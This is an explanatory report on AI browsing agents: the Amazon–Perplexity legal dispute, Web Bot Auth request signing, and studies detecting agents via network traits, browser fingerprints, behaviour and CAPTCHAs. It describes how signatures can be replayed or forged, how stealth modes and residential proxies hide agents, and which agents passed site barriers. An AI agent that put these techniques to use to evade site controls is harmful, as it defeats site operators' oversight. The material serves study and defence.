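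The court was also unconvinced that Amazon needed urgent protection. It considered the harm to the shopping experience abstract, partly because customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen if it bought the wrong thing. According to HaystackID, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks. Amazon's evidence of likely harm from this product was too weak for an order before trial, but that doesn't show that browsing agents are safe.

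The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had supported Perplexity along with Mozilla and others, and the court praised EFF's explanation of the technology. EFF welcomed the ruling, arguing that large companies too often use the CFAA against developers who only make tools for other people. It says it often has to discuss the risk of a CFAA claim when advising these developers. The concern extends beyond shopping, since website owners might also object to an accessibility tool or a price-comparison extension.

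### The limits of the decision

The court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to prove access by Perplexity. It said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and it did not resolve the dispute over the user agent string.

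The legal result could be different for a product with another design, even if the user might not notice the difference. Cooley's analysis of the appeal suggests that a company might itself be accessing a website if it had greater control over its agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website's. A cloud browsing agent such as ChatGPT Agent appears closer to that case, because its browser doesn't run on the user's machine.

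Agents that run on the user's own machine were already harder for websites to detect than cloud agents, and after this decision they are also harder to challenge under the CFAA. Developers now have a legal reason to prefer the local design.

The decision also doesn't bind courts in other parts of the United States, and it has no authority over other countries' computer-misuse laws. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how laws of this kind apply to AI agents.

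### Back to the district court, and the block on Muse

Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity. The August ruling stayed in place, and the case continued in the district court.

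On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August decision depended on the evidence then before the court, so new facts about how Comet works could reopen the question of access. But Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

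The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that could shop on the site, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store now received a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

Amazon says Meta's agent Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Both statements could be accurate, since Meta could store a password without showing it to the language model. Amazon would still object to a third party holding customers' login details.

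Amazon's spokesperson also said, more broadly, that apps which buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is reasonable for a service that places orders through its own systems, but less convincing for a browser on the customer's laptop, which is also a tool for visiting the shop. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

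### What a website can still do

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, which makes a contract claim against the customer the most obvious remaining option. To bring one, a website needs terms that clearly cover software acting for a customer and evidence that the customer accepted them. If a ban on "bots" was written with mass scraping in mind, it is arguable whether it covers an assistant that buys one pair of headphones.

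Such a claim is usually worth little in court. If a customer's agent buys the headphones at full price, the shop has made a sale and may struggle to show any loss. Closing the account is simpler, but the shop loses future orders. A warning may work better, because most customers probably don't know that using the assistant in their browser breaks a rule. HaystackID cites the writer Mike Masnick, who expects platforms to pursue users and compares this to the record industry's lawsuits against its customers.

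The decision also raises a question about users' liability under the CFAA. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might try to sue the user under the same statute, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments accompanying *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The claim looks weak for an ordinary purchase. *Van Buren* held that people don't exceed their authorised access when they obtain information they are allowed to see, even if their purpose is improper, and a customer is allowed to enter her own account. The claim would be stronger if Amazon had closed the account and she had found a way back in.

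Websites can still bring claims against providers. hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the CFAA, an anti-hacking law. But LinkedIn later succeeded on its contract claim, when the district court found that hiQ had breached the User Agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. A contract claim may be harder to bring against the maker of a browsing agent, because the maker may have no account or agreement with the website.

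A website operator without such an agreement may bring other claims, such as trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, in this case a server. That claim suits a very large number of requests better than a single agent that loads a few pages. Unfair competition and copyright claims may also be available, depending on what the provider does with the website's data.

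Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As he understands the disputed facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks. If courts follow that case, a provider that helps its users get past a website's defences may be easier to sue than one that only supplies software. Goldman warns that nobody knows how much help makes a provider liable, so such cases would be expensive to defend and their results inconsistent.

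A website can also use technical barriers, such as requiring a login, limiting how quickly an account acts, or asking for confirmation at checkout, which don't depend on winning any of these arguments. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to treat contract terms and technical measures as their main defence for data that any logged-in user can reach. A clear barrier may also help in court. Under *Van Buren*, access depends on whether the gate to a system is up or down, and a login page looks much more like a gate than a sentence in the terms does.

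Amazon's block on Muse shows how quickly a technical measure can work. After its request was refused, Amazon had a working block in place without waiting for a judge, whereas its case against Perplexity had by then lasted more than ten months. But Meta could change its software to get round the block, and Amazon would then have to notice the change.

### Why a disclosure rule is hard to enforce

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves. To enforce such a rule, a website must first recognise the agents that don't comply, which is the work the rule was supposed to spare it. If the Assistant sends the same browser name as Chrome, the website can't use that name to tell it apart from an ordinary customer.

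The rule also tends to bind the customer, who has accepted the terms, rather than the provider, who decides what the browser sends. A Comet user who read Amazon's conditions and wanted to follow them would have had no obvious way to make the Assistant identify itself, and could comply only by not using it. Perplexity could have changed the string in an update, but it had not accepted a duty to do so, and the Ninth Circuit didn't impose one.

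Incentives make this worse, because a provider that identifies its agent makes it easy to block, while a competitor's unidentified agent can keep shopping. If websites use disclosure only to exclude agents, they will mostly exclude those from the most cooperative providers. Providers would have more reason to identify their agents if websites offered something in return, such as reliable access or fewer security checks.

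A website can prove some violations by installing a commercial browser, running its agent on a test account and recording what the browser sends. This may be good evidence against a company such as Perplexity, which sells a standard product under its own name, but it doesn't show which customers used the agent on a particular day. The test is even less useful against open-source agents, because each user can change the software and there may be no company to sue.

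A website may still be able to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. Amazon blocked Muse while complaining that it did not identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Fingerprinting, which recognises software by its technical and behavioural traits, can sometimes detect such agents, but it can also mistake human customers for them. A customer who pastes in her address and checks out quickly might receive a warning about an AI agent she has never used, and she would have no easy way to prove that she did the shopping herself. Cryptographically signed requests don't help here, because a signature can only confirm an identity that the agent has claimed.

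## Asking agents to identify themselves

Amazon wanted Comet's agent to identify itself so that Amazon could decide how to treat it. Providers have long been able to identify their agents by putting a name in the user agent string and by publishing a list of the agents' network addresses. Since 2025 some have also signed their agents' requests with Web Bot Auth.

### Names and address lists

OpenAI's search crawler shows how the older methods work. Its user agent string resembles that of Chrome on a Mac but adds the name "OAI-SearchBot" and a link to an explanation. OpenAI also publishes the crawler's IP address ranges, which websites can check. In March 2026, Google added the name Google-Agent and IP address ranges for its user-triggered agents, according to its *Changelog*.

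The name in a user-agent string is easy to forge because the sender writes it. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that forgery can also hurt the bot being impersonated, because a website may block its name after the impostor misbehaves. Websites also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent that runs on Chromium may have good reason to call itself Chromium.

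An address is harder to fake, since the website sends its reply there, but it identifies a machine and not the software on it. Many agents run on rented cloud servers. As Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the cloud company publishes those addresses as its own and the agent's provider publishes them again, with little to connect them to the provider. Other customers may use the same address, and their behaviour can get it blocked. A provider can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and needs specialist knowledge. A provider that changes addresses loses whatever reputation it had built up with websites.

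A provider could instead agree on a secret password with each website. This works if the agent visits only a few partner sites, but not if it might visit any site on the web.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, announced the first drafts of Web Bot Auth in April 2025 (Meunier, 2025). The scheme builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests. The paper by Meunier and Major is its current draft.

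Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of matching keys. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them, but nobody can use the public key to sign. The process has five steps:

1. The provider generates a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard location on its own domain. OpenAI's directory, for instance, is on chatgpt.com.
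3. When the agent makes a request, the software that sends it combines selected parts of the request into a short text and signs this text with the private key. The signature travels with the request in its headers, the lines of information that come before any content.
4. The website's server finds the directory's location in the headers, fetches the public key and stores a copy for later requests.
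5. The server assembles the same short text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed any of the signed parts, or signed with a different key, the check fails.

The browser or the infrastructure around it does the signing, without involving the language model. The provider and the website don't need to have dealt with each other before. A website can leave the checking to a company, such as Cloudflare, that receives requests on its behalf.

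A successful check gives the website the directory's address as an identifier, which it can record, limit or block much as it would an IP address. Because the identifier doesn't depend on the key, the provider can replace its key without losing its reputation.

### A signed request

Suppose a travel assistant, whose provider owns the domain tripagent.example, requests a page about a room from hotel.example at noon on 1 December 2026. The request carries three extra headers. The Signature header holds the signature, Signature-Agent gives the location of the key directory, and Signature-Input holds the details the server needs to check the signature.

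| Item | Value in this request | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | tripagent.example, as a secure web address | Tells the server where to find the public key |
| Signed parts | The website's name (hotel.example) and the Signature-Agent value | Fix what nobody can change without breaking the signature |
| keyid | A code calculated from the public key | Picks the right key if the directory holds several |
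| created | 1796126400 | Records when the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1796126460 | Ends the signature's validity, here after one minute |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature as belonging to this scheme |

Suppose a dishonest employee at the hotel copies these headers and sends them to bank.example, hoping to pass as the travel assistant. The bank's server checks the signature against text containing the bank's own name, but the assistant signed text containing the hotel's name, so the check fails. Every website an agent visits receives a valid signature from it, so without this protection any of them could impersonate the agent on other sites.

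If the employee sends the copied request back to the hotel's website at five past twelve, the server can reject it because it has expired. But within the first minute, the copy would work. It would even work for a different page or a booking, because this example signs only the minimum that the draft requires. An agent can limit the signature to one type of request and one page by also signing the method (whether it is fetching a page or submitting something) and the page's path. To protect the contents of a form, it has to add and sign a digest, a short code calculated from those contents.

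A nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once, can prevent even an immediate replay if the server remembers which values it has seen. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot developers, recommends including one but says Cloudflare doesn't yet check it. Cloudflare relies on short expiry times instead and suggests a minute is often enough. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, which leaves much more time for a replay. Encryption reduces the danger because it stops eavesdroppers on the network from reading the headers, but the receiving website and any company that handles its traffic can still read them.

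The software developer Simon Willison captured a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The agent had signed the website's name, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent value, and the signature was valid for one hour. Anyone who copied the signature could therefore have used it to fetch the same page during that hour, but not to submit a form. The request's user agent string named Chrome.

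A stolen private key is more serious than a copied request because the thief can sign new requests to any website. The draft includes no way to revoke a key. The provider can remove the key from the directory, but a server that has stored a copy will keep accepting it until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

A server also has to confirm that the key belongs to the directory named in the request. If it only looks up the keyid among all the keys it knows, an attacker can sign with a key from their own directory, name OpenAI's address in Signature-Agent, and pass as OpenAI. OpenAI would have no way to notice, because the server would never contact OpenAI's directory.

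### The draft and its adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, gives April 2026 as the target for sending a finished specification to the IETF's steering group. The group missed that target, and the signature proposal became an official working-group document only on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major's draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and its details may still change.

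Providers have started signing their agents' requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests, and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel check the signatures automatically. These companies deliver or protect traffic for many websites, so a site that uses one of them doesn't have to build its own check. But at launch, the browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, the actions shops most want to know about.

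Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a trial in which Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent. Google advises websites to keep checking names, IP addresses and reverse DNS, a lookup that finds the domain name registered for an address.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supports both sides of the scheme. It offers developers a cloud browser for their agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025), the browser signs requests and registers the agent's identity with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security. Signing benefits developers because their agents face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep software out. AWS (2025) also announced that the firewall it sells to filter requests to websites would check signatures and let verified agents through by default.

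These services don't all use the same version of the scheme. The current draft requires the agent to put a label in front of the address in Signature-Agent. According to Cloudflare's guide, last updated in August 2026, Cloudflare rejects this labelled form and accepts only an older one. OpenAI sends the older form, while Google sends the labelled one. If Google's and Cloudflare's documentation is up to date, Google's signatures would fail Cloudflare's standard check, and Cloudflare would have to recognise Google-Agent some other way.

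The signing agents that OpenAI, Google and AWS describe all run in the cloud, where browsing agents are already easiest to recognise. Signing is harder for an agent inside the user's own browser. Meunier's first demonstration did it with a Chrome extension, but a private key shared across millions of laptops wouldn't stay secret for long. The provider could give each copy its own key, but that key would then identify one person's browser on every site they visited. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals for this reason.

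### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from a particular directory signed the covered parts of a request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can also register a domain that resembles OpenAI's, publish a key there and produce valid signatures, so a website still has to know which domains it trusts.

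The signature also doesn't identify the user. Suppose two people send the same cloud agent to a hotel's website, one to compare room prices and the other to test whether stolen card numbers still work. The website receives the same verified identity from both. If it blocks that identity, it also blocks the honest customer. It can tell the two users apart only by other means, such as a login or their behaviour.

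Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls this problem "transitive trust". A website may trust the company that runs an agent but not everyone who uses it. Cloudflare therefore labels such services as intermediaries, to distinguish them from bots that a single operator controls. It is also experimenting with a header in which an intermediary can name a party further back in the chain. The example in Cloudflare's guide names only "openai". That would help if OpenAI's agent used another company's browser, but it would not help the hotel find the thief.

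A signature also doesn't show what the user authorised. If a customer asks for a refundable room and the agent books a non-refundable one, both the searches and the booking can carry valid signatures. So can requests from an agent that a malicious page has hijacked. An agent can add a header that describes its purpose and sign that too, but the signature would only prove that the agent made the statement. The working group's charter excludes both authenticating end users and defining a standard vocabulary for bots' intentions.

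Several signatures on one request don't solve this either. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a remote browser run by another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves the rules for delegation to later work.

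Websites still decide whether to admit signed agents. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* warns developers that site owners may block, monitor or slow down agents regardless of signatures. Site owners may also charge, and AWS (2026) has added a feature that lets them set different policies and prices for verified and unverified agents. An agent that is quoted a price can send proof of payment to get the page. Paid access is one thing a website can offer agents in return for identifying themselves.

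### Why a missing signature proves nothing

Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those that people make in their own browsers. Meunier and Major write that a server that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". The request could come from a person, an honest agent whose provider hasn't adopted the scheme, or an attacker.

A provider that supports signing may still send unsigned requests. Google, for example, signs only some Google-Agent requests. A website that blocked every unsigned request under that name would block genuine Google traffic, so Google recommends falling back on address checks. According to Amazon, Comet and Muse didn't identify themselves at all.

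Signatures can also get lost or become impossible to check. OpenAI advises websites that block its browser by mistake to check that no intermediate server is removing the headers. If a provider's key directory is offline, a server without a stored copy of the key can't verify any requests from that provider. Meunier and Major recommend that servers distinguish three results: verified, invalid (the signature failed a check) and unverified (the server couldn't assess the request).

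A website can refuse an unsigned request and ask the sender to retry with a signature. Ordinary browsers can't sign requests, so a site that required signatures from everyone would shut out its human visitors. The site would first have to detect likely agents and ask only them, and the working group's charter leaves out methods for distinguishing people from bots that don't take part.

### The dispute over registration and anonymity

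Any developer with a domain can publish a key for Web Bot Auth without anyone's permission, and Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* presents the scheme as a way to validate bots without fixed lists or opaque partnerships. But websites still have to decide which signers to trust, and many leave this to their security company.

Cloudflare, for example, asks developers to submit their bots for review and may reject them. To become "verified", a bot must identify itself honestly and behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to reasonable request rates. If an organisation repeatedly breaks the policy, Cloudflare may withdraw verified status from all of that organisation's bots. Such a decision can affect a bot's access to a large part of the web because many sites use Cloudflare's network.

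Agent Community's blog post *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes this arrangement as both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. It objects that bots have to reach a minimum volume of traffic and are removed from the list if they become inactive. A large provider would easily meet these conditions, but a researcher who runs a small study twice a year might not.

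The objections disrupted the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), the chairs abandoned the planned technical presentations to discuss what problem the group was trying to solve. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, using a bot to check the prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also argued that websites and evasive bots would continue their cat-and-mouse game regardless, so the main effect could be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

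Eric Rescorla argued at the same meeting that the internet is for its users and that the group should protect anonymous browsing. On this view, websites can legitimately complain about bots that overload them, but they can deal with excessive traffic without identifying every bot. Alissa Cooper similarly asked whether identity was just a poor substitute for judging behaviour.

Supporters of signing reply that the existing system already favours large companies. Nottingham explains that a small bot on rented servers may inherit a bad reputation from whoever used its address before, and loses any good reputation when it moves. A signature would let it keep the same identity on any server. Meunier told the Montréal meeting that fair access for bots was one of the aims. Nottingham's point is a good argument against relying on addresses, but small developers benefit only if websites are willing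 to admit unfamiliar signers. Where a security company has to approve each signer first, small developers face that obstacle instead.

A standard format for lists of signers might make approval less dependent on any one company. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes one, along with a machine-readable "card" that describes an agent. Different organisations could then in principle publish competing lists, though websites might still choose the few that everyone else uses.

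On anonymity, supporters can point out that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol, and that the draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Nottingham adds that a bot that looks like an ordinary browser would probably still be able to check prices. But the draft can't stop websites from blocking unsigned traffic they suspect is automated. If enough websites did so, agents would in practice have to sign.

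Signatures also give large providers a privacy advantage. All ChatGPT users share the same signature when they browse through it, so it reveals very little about any one of them. But a person who runs an open-source agent and signs with a key on her own domain would be recognisable at every website she sent it to.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different system, meant to control bots without identifying them. An organisation called an anchor checks that a bot's operator meets a published condition, such as being a registered company or paying $100, and issues an endorsement. When the bot visits a new website, it proves that it has an endorsement from that anchor by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The website, or a service working for it, then gives the bot a credential that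 allows a limited number of requests.

The website can tell which anchor approved the bot, but not which bot it is, and it can't use the credential to link the bot's separate visits. The proof includes a code that stays the same for a given bot, website and period of time, so a bot can't get several credentials by reusing its endorsement. In the Consumer Reports case, the shop could limit how many pages the bot loaded but couldn't use the credential to single it out, though it might still recognise the bot by its address or other traits.

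Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system can't support allowlists or blocklists of individual bots, and that websites couldn't use it to audit a particular bot's actions. Someone would also have to choose the anchors. If websites accepted only a few, those anchors would have much of the gatekeeping power that critics object to in Cloudflare's programme, although they couldn't follow a bot from site to site. The proposal is at an early stage and hasn't had significant security analysis. The working group is still taking it seriously, and its July 2026 agenda gave 40 minutes each to the anonymous system and to signatures (IETF, 2026).

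## Detecting browsing agents on a website

When a browsing agent doesn't identify itself, a website must infer its presence from traffic. The site first sees the network address, then the opening message of the encrypted connection, then the browser's properties, and finally the visitor's behaviour on the page. The early evidence is easy to collect and lets the site act before serving anything. But it can't distinguish a user from an agent running in that user's own browser, because both use the same connection and software.

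### Address and opening message

Commercial services list IP addresses that belong to data centres or have a history of abuse. When Fayolle and colleagues sent agents to their test websites, ChatGPT Agent always arrived from Cloudflare's network, and one such service classed 88% of its addresses as data-centre addresses. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, sent their traffic through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that a company rents out, and the service classed only 1–2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses.

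A local agent needs no proxy because it already uses its owner's internet connection and IP address. A site that blocked that address would also block the owner, and probably everyone else in the household or office.

The browser then opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. Its first message, the Client Hello, is unencrypted and lists the encryption methods and optional features that the browser supports. The list varies between programs, so a site can condense it into a short code, for example in JA4 format, and compare it with the codes of known software. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 different codes, including one that only ChatGPT Agent produced. The local agents mostly had the same codes as a person using Chrome, because they also connected through Chrome.

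The Client Hello can also reveal more about the computer than about the agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that six agents fell into two groups by the order in which they listed their preferred encryption methods. Chromium bases that order partly on whether the processor has special hardware for one common method. The grouping therefore probably reflected the machines the agents ran on, and an agent could change groups by moving to another server.

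Fayolle and colleagues tested how well this early evidence identifies the tool behind each visit by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. It was right 60% of the time from network information alone, 45% from the Client Hello alone and 81% from both together. With both, it made no errors on the cloud agents, and nearly all its mistakes were between tools running on the researchers' own machines.

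### Browser properties

A page's script can often identify cloud agents from the browser properties it reads, because these agents tend to run on standardised machines with unusual settings. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. A person's computer could have that screen size, but 13 cores would be very unusual.

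A site can also look for contradictions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified itself as running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows and Linux keyboard shortcut. The headers sent with each request can conflict too. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of Browser Use's requests had headers that described the request's purpose in a way no ordinary browser would.

These clues are weaker against an agent in the user's own browser, because the screen, fonts and time zone are the user's. Three of the local agents that Wang and colleagues tested had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The humans in that study used their own computers and none shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn that such overlap may occur in practice. It seems almost unavoidable for someone who uses Claude for Chrome, since her browser has largely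 the same properties whether she or Claude is clicking.

### Behaviour on the page

Wang and colleagues' FP-Agent study, published in May 2026, examines what agents do on a web page. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying to a forum discussion. Seven agents (ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) carried out 1,000 trials each. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times. A script recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour.

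ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text in one go, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys less than ten milliseconds apart on average. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly than these agents, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

Agents also scrolled differently, either jumping straight to the target item or moving in a series of short bursts. Their pointer appeared at each button at the moment of the click, while a student's pointer left a continuous trail. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because people also paste text, and password managers fill in forms without any typing.

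The researchers trained a classifier to sort sessions into eight types, one for each agent and one for humans, and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions labelled as a given type that belong to it, and recall is the share of that type's sessions that the classifier identifies correctly. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

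Recall alone is a misleading measure of agent detection. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), one classifier caught every agent by labelling every visitor an agent. Its recall for agents was perfect, but its precision was only a third, because humans, conventional bots and agents each made up a third of the test data. Its F1 score was 0.5 for agents and zero for the other two groups.

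The FP-Agent scores below are averages over the types. The first column comes from new sessions of tasks the classifier had already seen. The other columns come from testing the classifier on a task left out of its training.

| Evidence used | Familiar tasks | New task: forum | New task: flights | New task: shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
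| Behaviour | Above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A classifier can identify agents from their behaviour almost perfectly on tasks it was trained on, but much less reliably on new ones, partly because different tasks call for different actions. Filling in a flight form, for example, involves many short entries and menus, and a classifier trained only on shopping and forum posts hasn't learned how each agent handles them. A website that bought a detector trained on other companies' pages could have the same problem.

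The high scores in the bottom row, which combines both kinds of evidence, may be partly an artefact of the experiment. Each agent ran on the same few machines in every task, and Wang and colleagues found that the local agents' browser fingerprints mostly reflected those machines. The classifier could therefore have identified an agent by the test laptop it ran on. That wouldn't work for a shop, whose customers use thousands of different computers.

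Behavioural evidence also takes time to accumulate. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of evidence, but took about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most of the agents had finished the task. A shop that waited that long might identify an agent only after the agent had placed its order.

Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots on the same website. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and so probably identified itself. They also stopped some requests that the companies behind Claude and Comet sent from their own servers, but the agents in the local browsers still completed the tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on these agents on this website, while Cloudflare's free tools are mainly for blocking known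 AI crawlers. It also doesn't show how Cloudflare's paid detection would have performed.

Many websites seem to identify AI agents by the name the agent gives. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that about one site in five refused an agent that declared itself to be AI, and that most of these refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. The sites that then let it in had no effective way to recognise the same agent under another name.

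Another weakness of older bot detectors is that they have only two labels, human and bot. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such detectors on people and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but the researchers think this was a coincidence, for example because the agents produced no scroll-wheel signals. After being retrained with "agent" as a third label, the detectors found every agent. This suggests that a site should train its detector on examples of agents, though the experiment covered only one agent.

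### CAPTCHAs and other barriers

A website can set visitors a challenge as well as observe them. Fayolle and colleagues tested this in a study led by the French research institute Inria and published in June 2026. They built seven websites with one type of defence each, two that combined several, and one with no protection. They sent six agents to the sites, along with older scraping and automation tools, and collected 1,383 usable visits. To succeed, a visitor had to get in and submit a short post.

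| Barrier | How it works | Agents it stopped with ordinary settings | Others it stopped only in a stealth setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | None | None |
| Name filter | Refuses listed user agent names | None | None |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visitor without showing a puzzle | Skyvern | Crawl4AI, Browser Use |
| Prosopo | Shows a check that the visitor must complete | Crawl4AI, Browser Use, Skyvern, and Claude for Chrome with one of two models | None |
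| Anubis | Makes the browser do a calculation | None | None |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Examines the browser in the background | ChatGPT Agent | Crawl4AI |
| Cloudflare bot blocking | Challenges suspicious traffic and blocks known AI crawlers | Crawl4AI | Browser Use |

OpenClaw passed every barrier, including both combinations, and so did Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. Anubis stopped simple scrapers that couldn't run its calculation, but every agent had a full browser that could. This kind of calculation makes mass scraping more expensive but hardly affects an agent that visits a few pages for one customer.

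Some of the failures were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo check in 20 attempts, citing rules against bypassing human verification, and the researchers counted these visits as blocked. The check works in such cases only because the provider has told its agent to respect it, and a less scrupulous provider could leave that instruction out.

The test conditions may also have made the defences look weaker than they are. Cloudflare's bot blocking let through even simple scrapers that identified themselves as bots, and the researchers think this was because the traffic came from a university network with a good reputation. The same tools might have been blocked more often from a rented server.

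Stealth settings, which are meant to hide signs of automation, often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's bot blocking in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode, which sent its traffic from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some browser properties but not others, so they no longer matched. However, Crawl4AI got past Cloudflare's bot blocking only with stealth switched on.

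Agents that passed the barriers still left recognisable traits. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier combined the network, connection and browser evidence and identified the right type of visitor 99.3% of the time, without using behavioural data. This accuracy is surprising for Claude for Chrome, which ran in the same version of Chrome and on the same machines as some of the human visits. The classifier may have relied on details of how the researchers set up each session, which a website couldn't count on finding among its own visitors.

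The human comparison was also very small, with 40 visits from two of the researchers' own machines, the same two that ran the local agents. Using the same machines allows a fair comparison between an agent and its user, but the results give little evidence of how often the classifier would mistake other people on other computers for agents.

### Sessions that change hands

The experiments above assume that each session belongs entirely to a human or to an agent, but the Precursor data showed that control can switch between them partway through. Lee and Elmore also report that suspicious behaviour often starts mid-session. Precursor made 206 million evaluations across more than 73,000 domains in one day, but Lee and Elmore don't say what share of sessions follow either pattern.

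A CAPTCHA on the first page can't detect an AI assistant that takes over at checkout after the shopper has solved the puzzle herself. The network address, opening message and login may all stay the same after the handover, so the best evidence is a change in behaviour.

Averages over the whole session would hide that change, because ten minutes of human scrolling would outweigh a twenty-second checkout. The site has to judge short stretches separately, but detection is less accurate with less evidence. Kang and colleagues' classifier scored only a little above 0.6 after three requests, although it was perfect on complete sessions. A site could concentrate on the steps where an agent matters most, such as changing a delivery address, but a step with only two clicks may not provide enough evidence for a reliable judgement.

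### What near-perfect scores mean

Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy in telling apart six agents and humans. Most of these studies report similar results, but under conditions that a live website can't reproduce.

In most of the tests, the classifier had been trained on every agent it had to recognise. Wang and colleagues say that FP-Agent isn't designed to identify new agents as separate types. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested what happens with an unfamiliar agent. They recorded 14 language models working on Wikipedia and Amazon, and tried to identify the model behind an agent from its clicks, scrolling and timing. When the classifier had been trained on all 14, its F1 reached 0.96.

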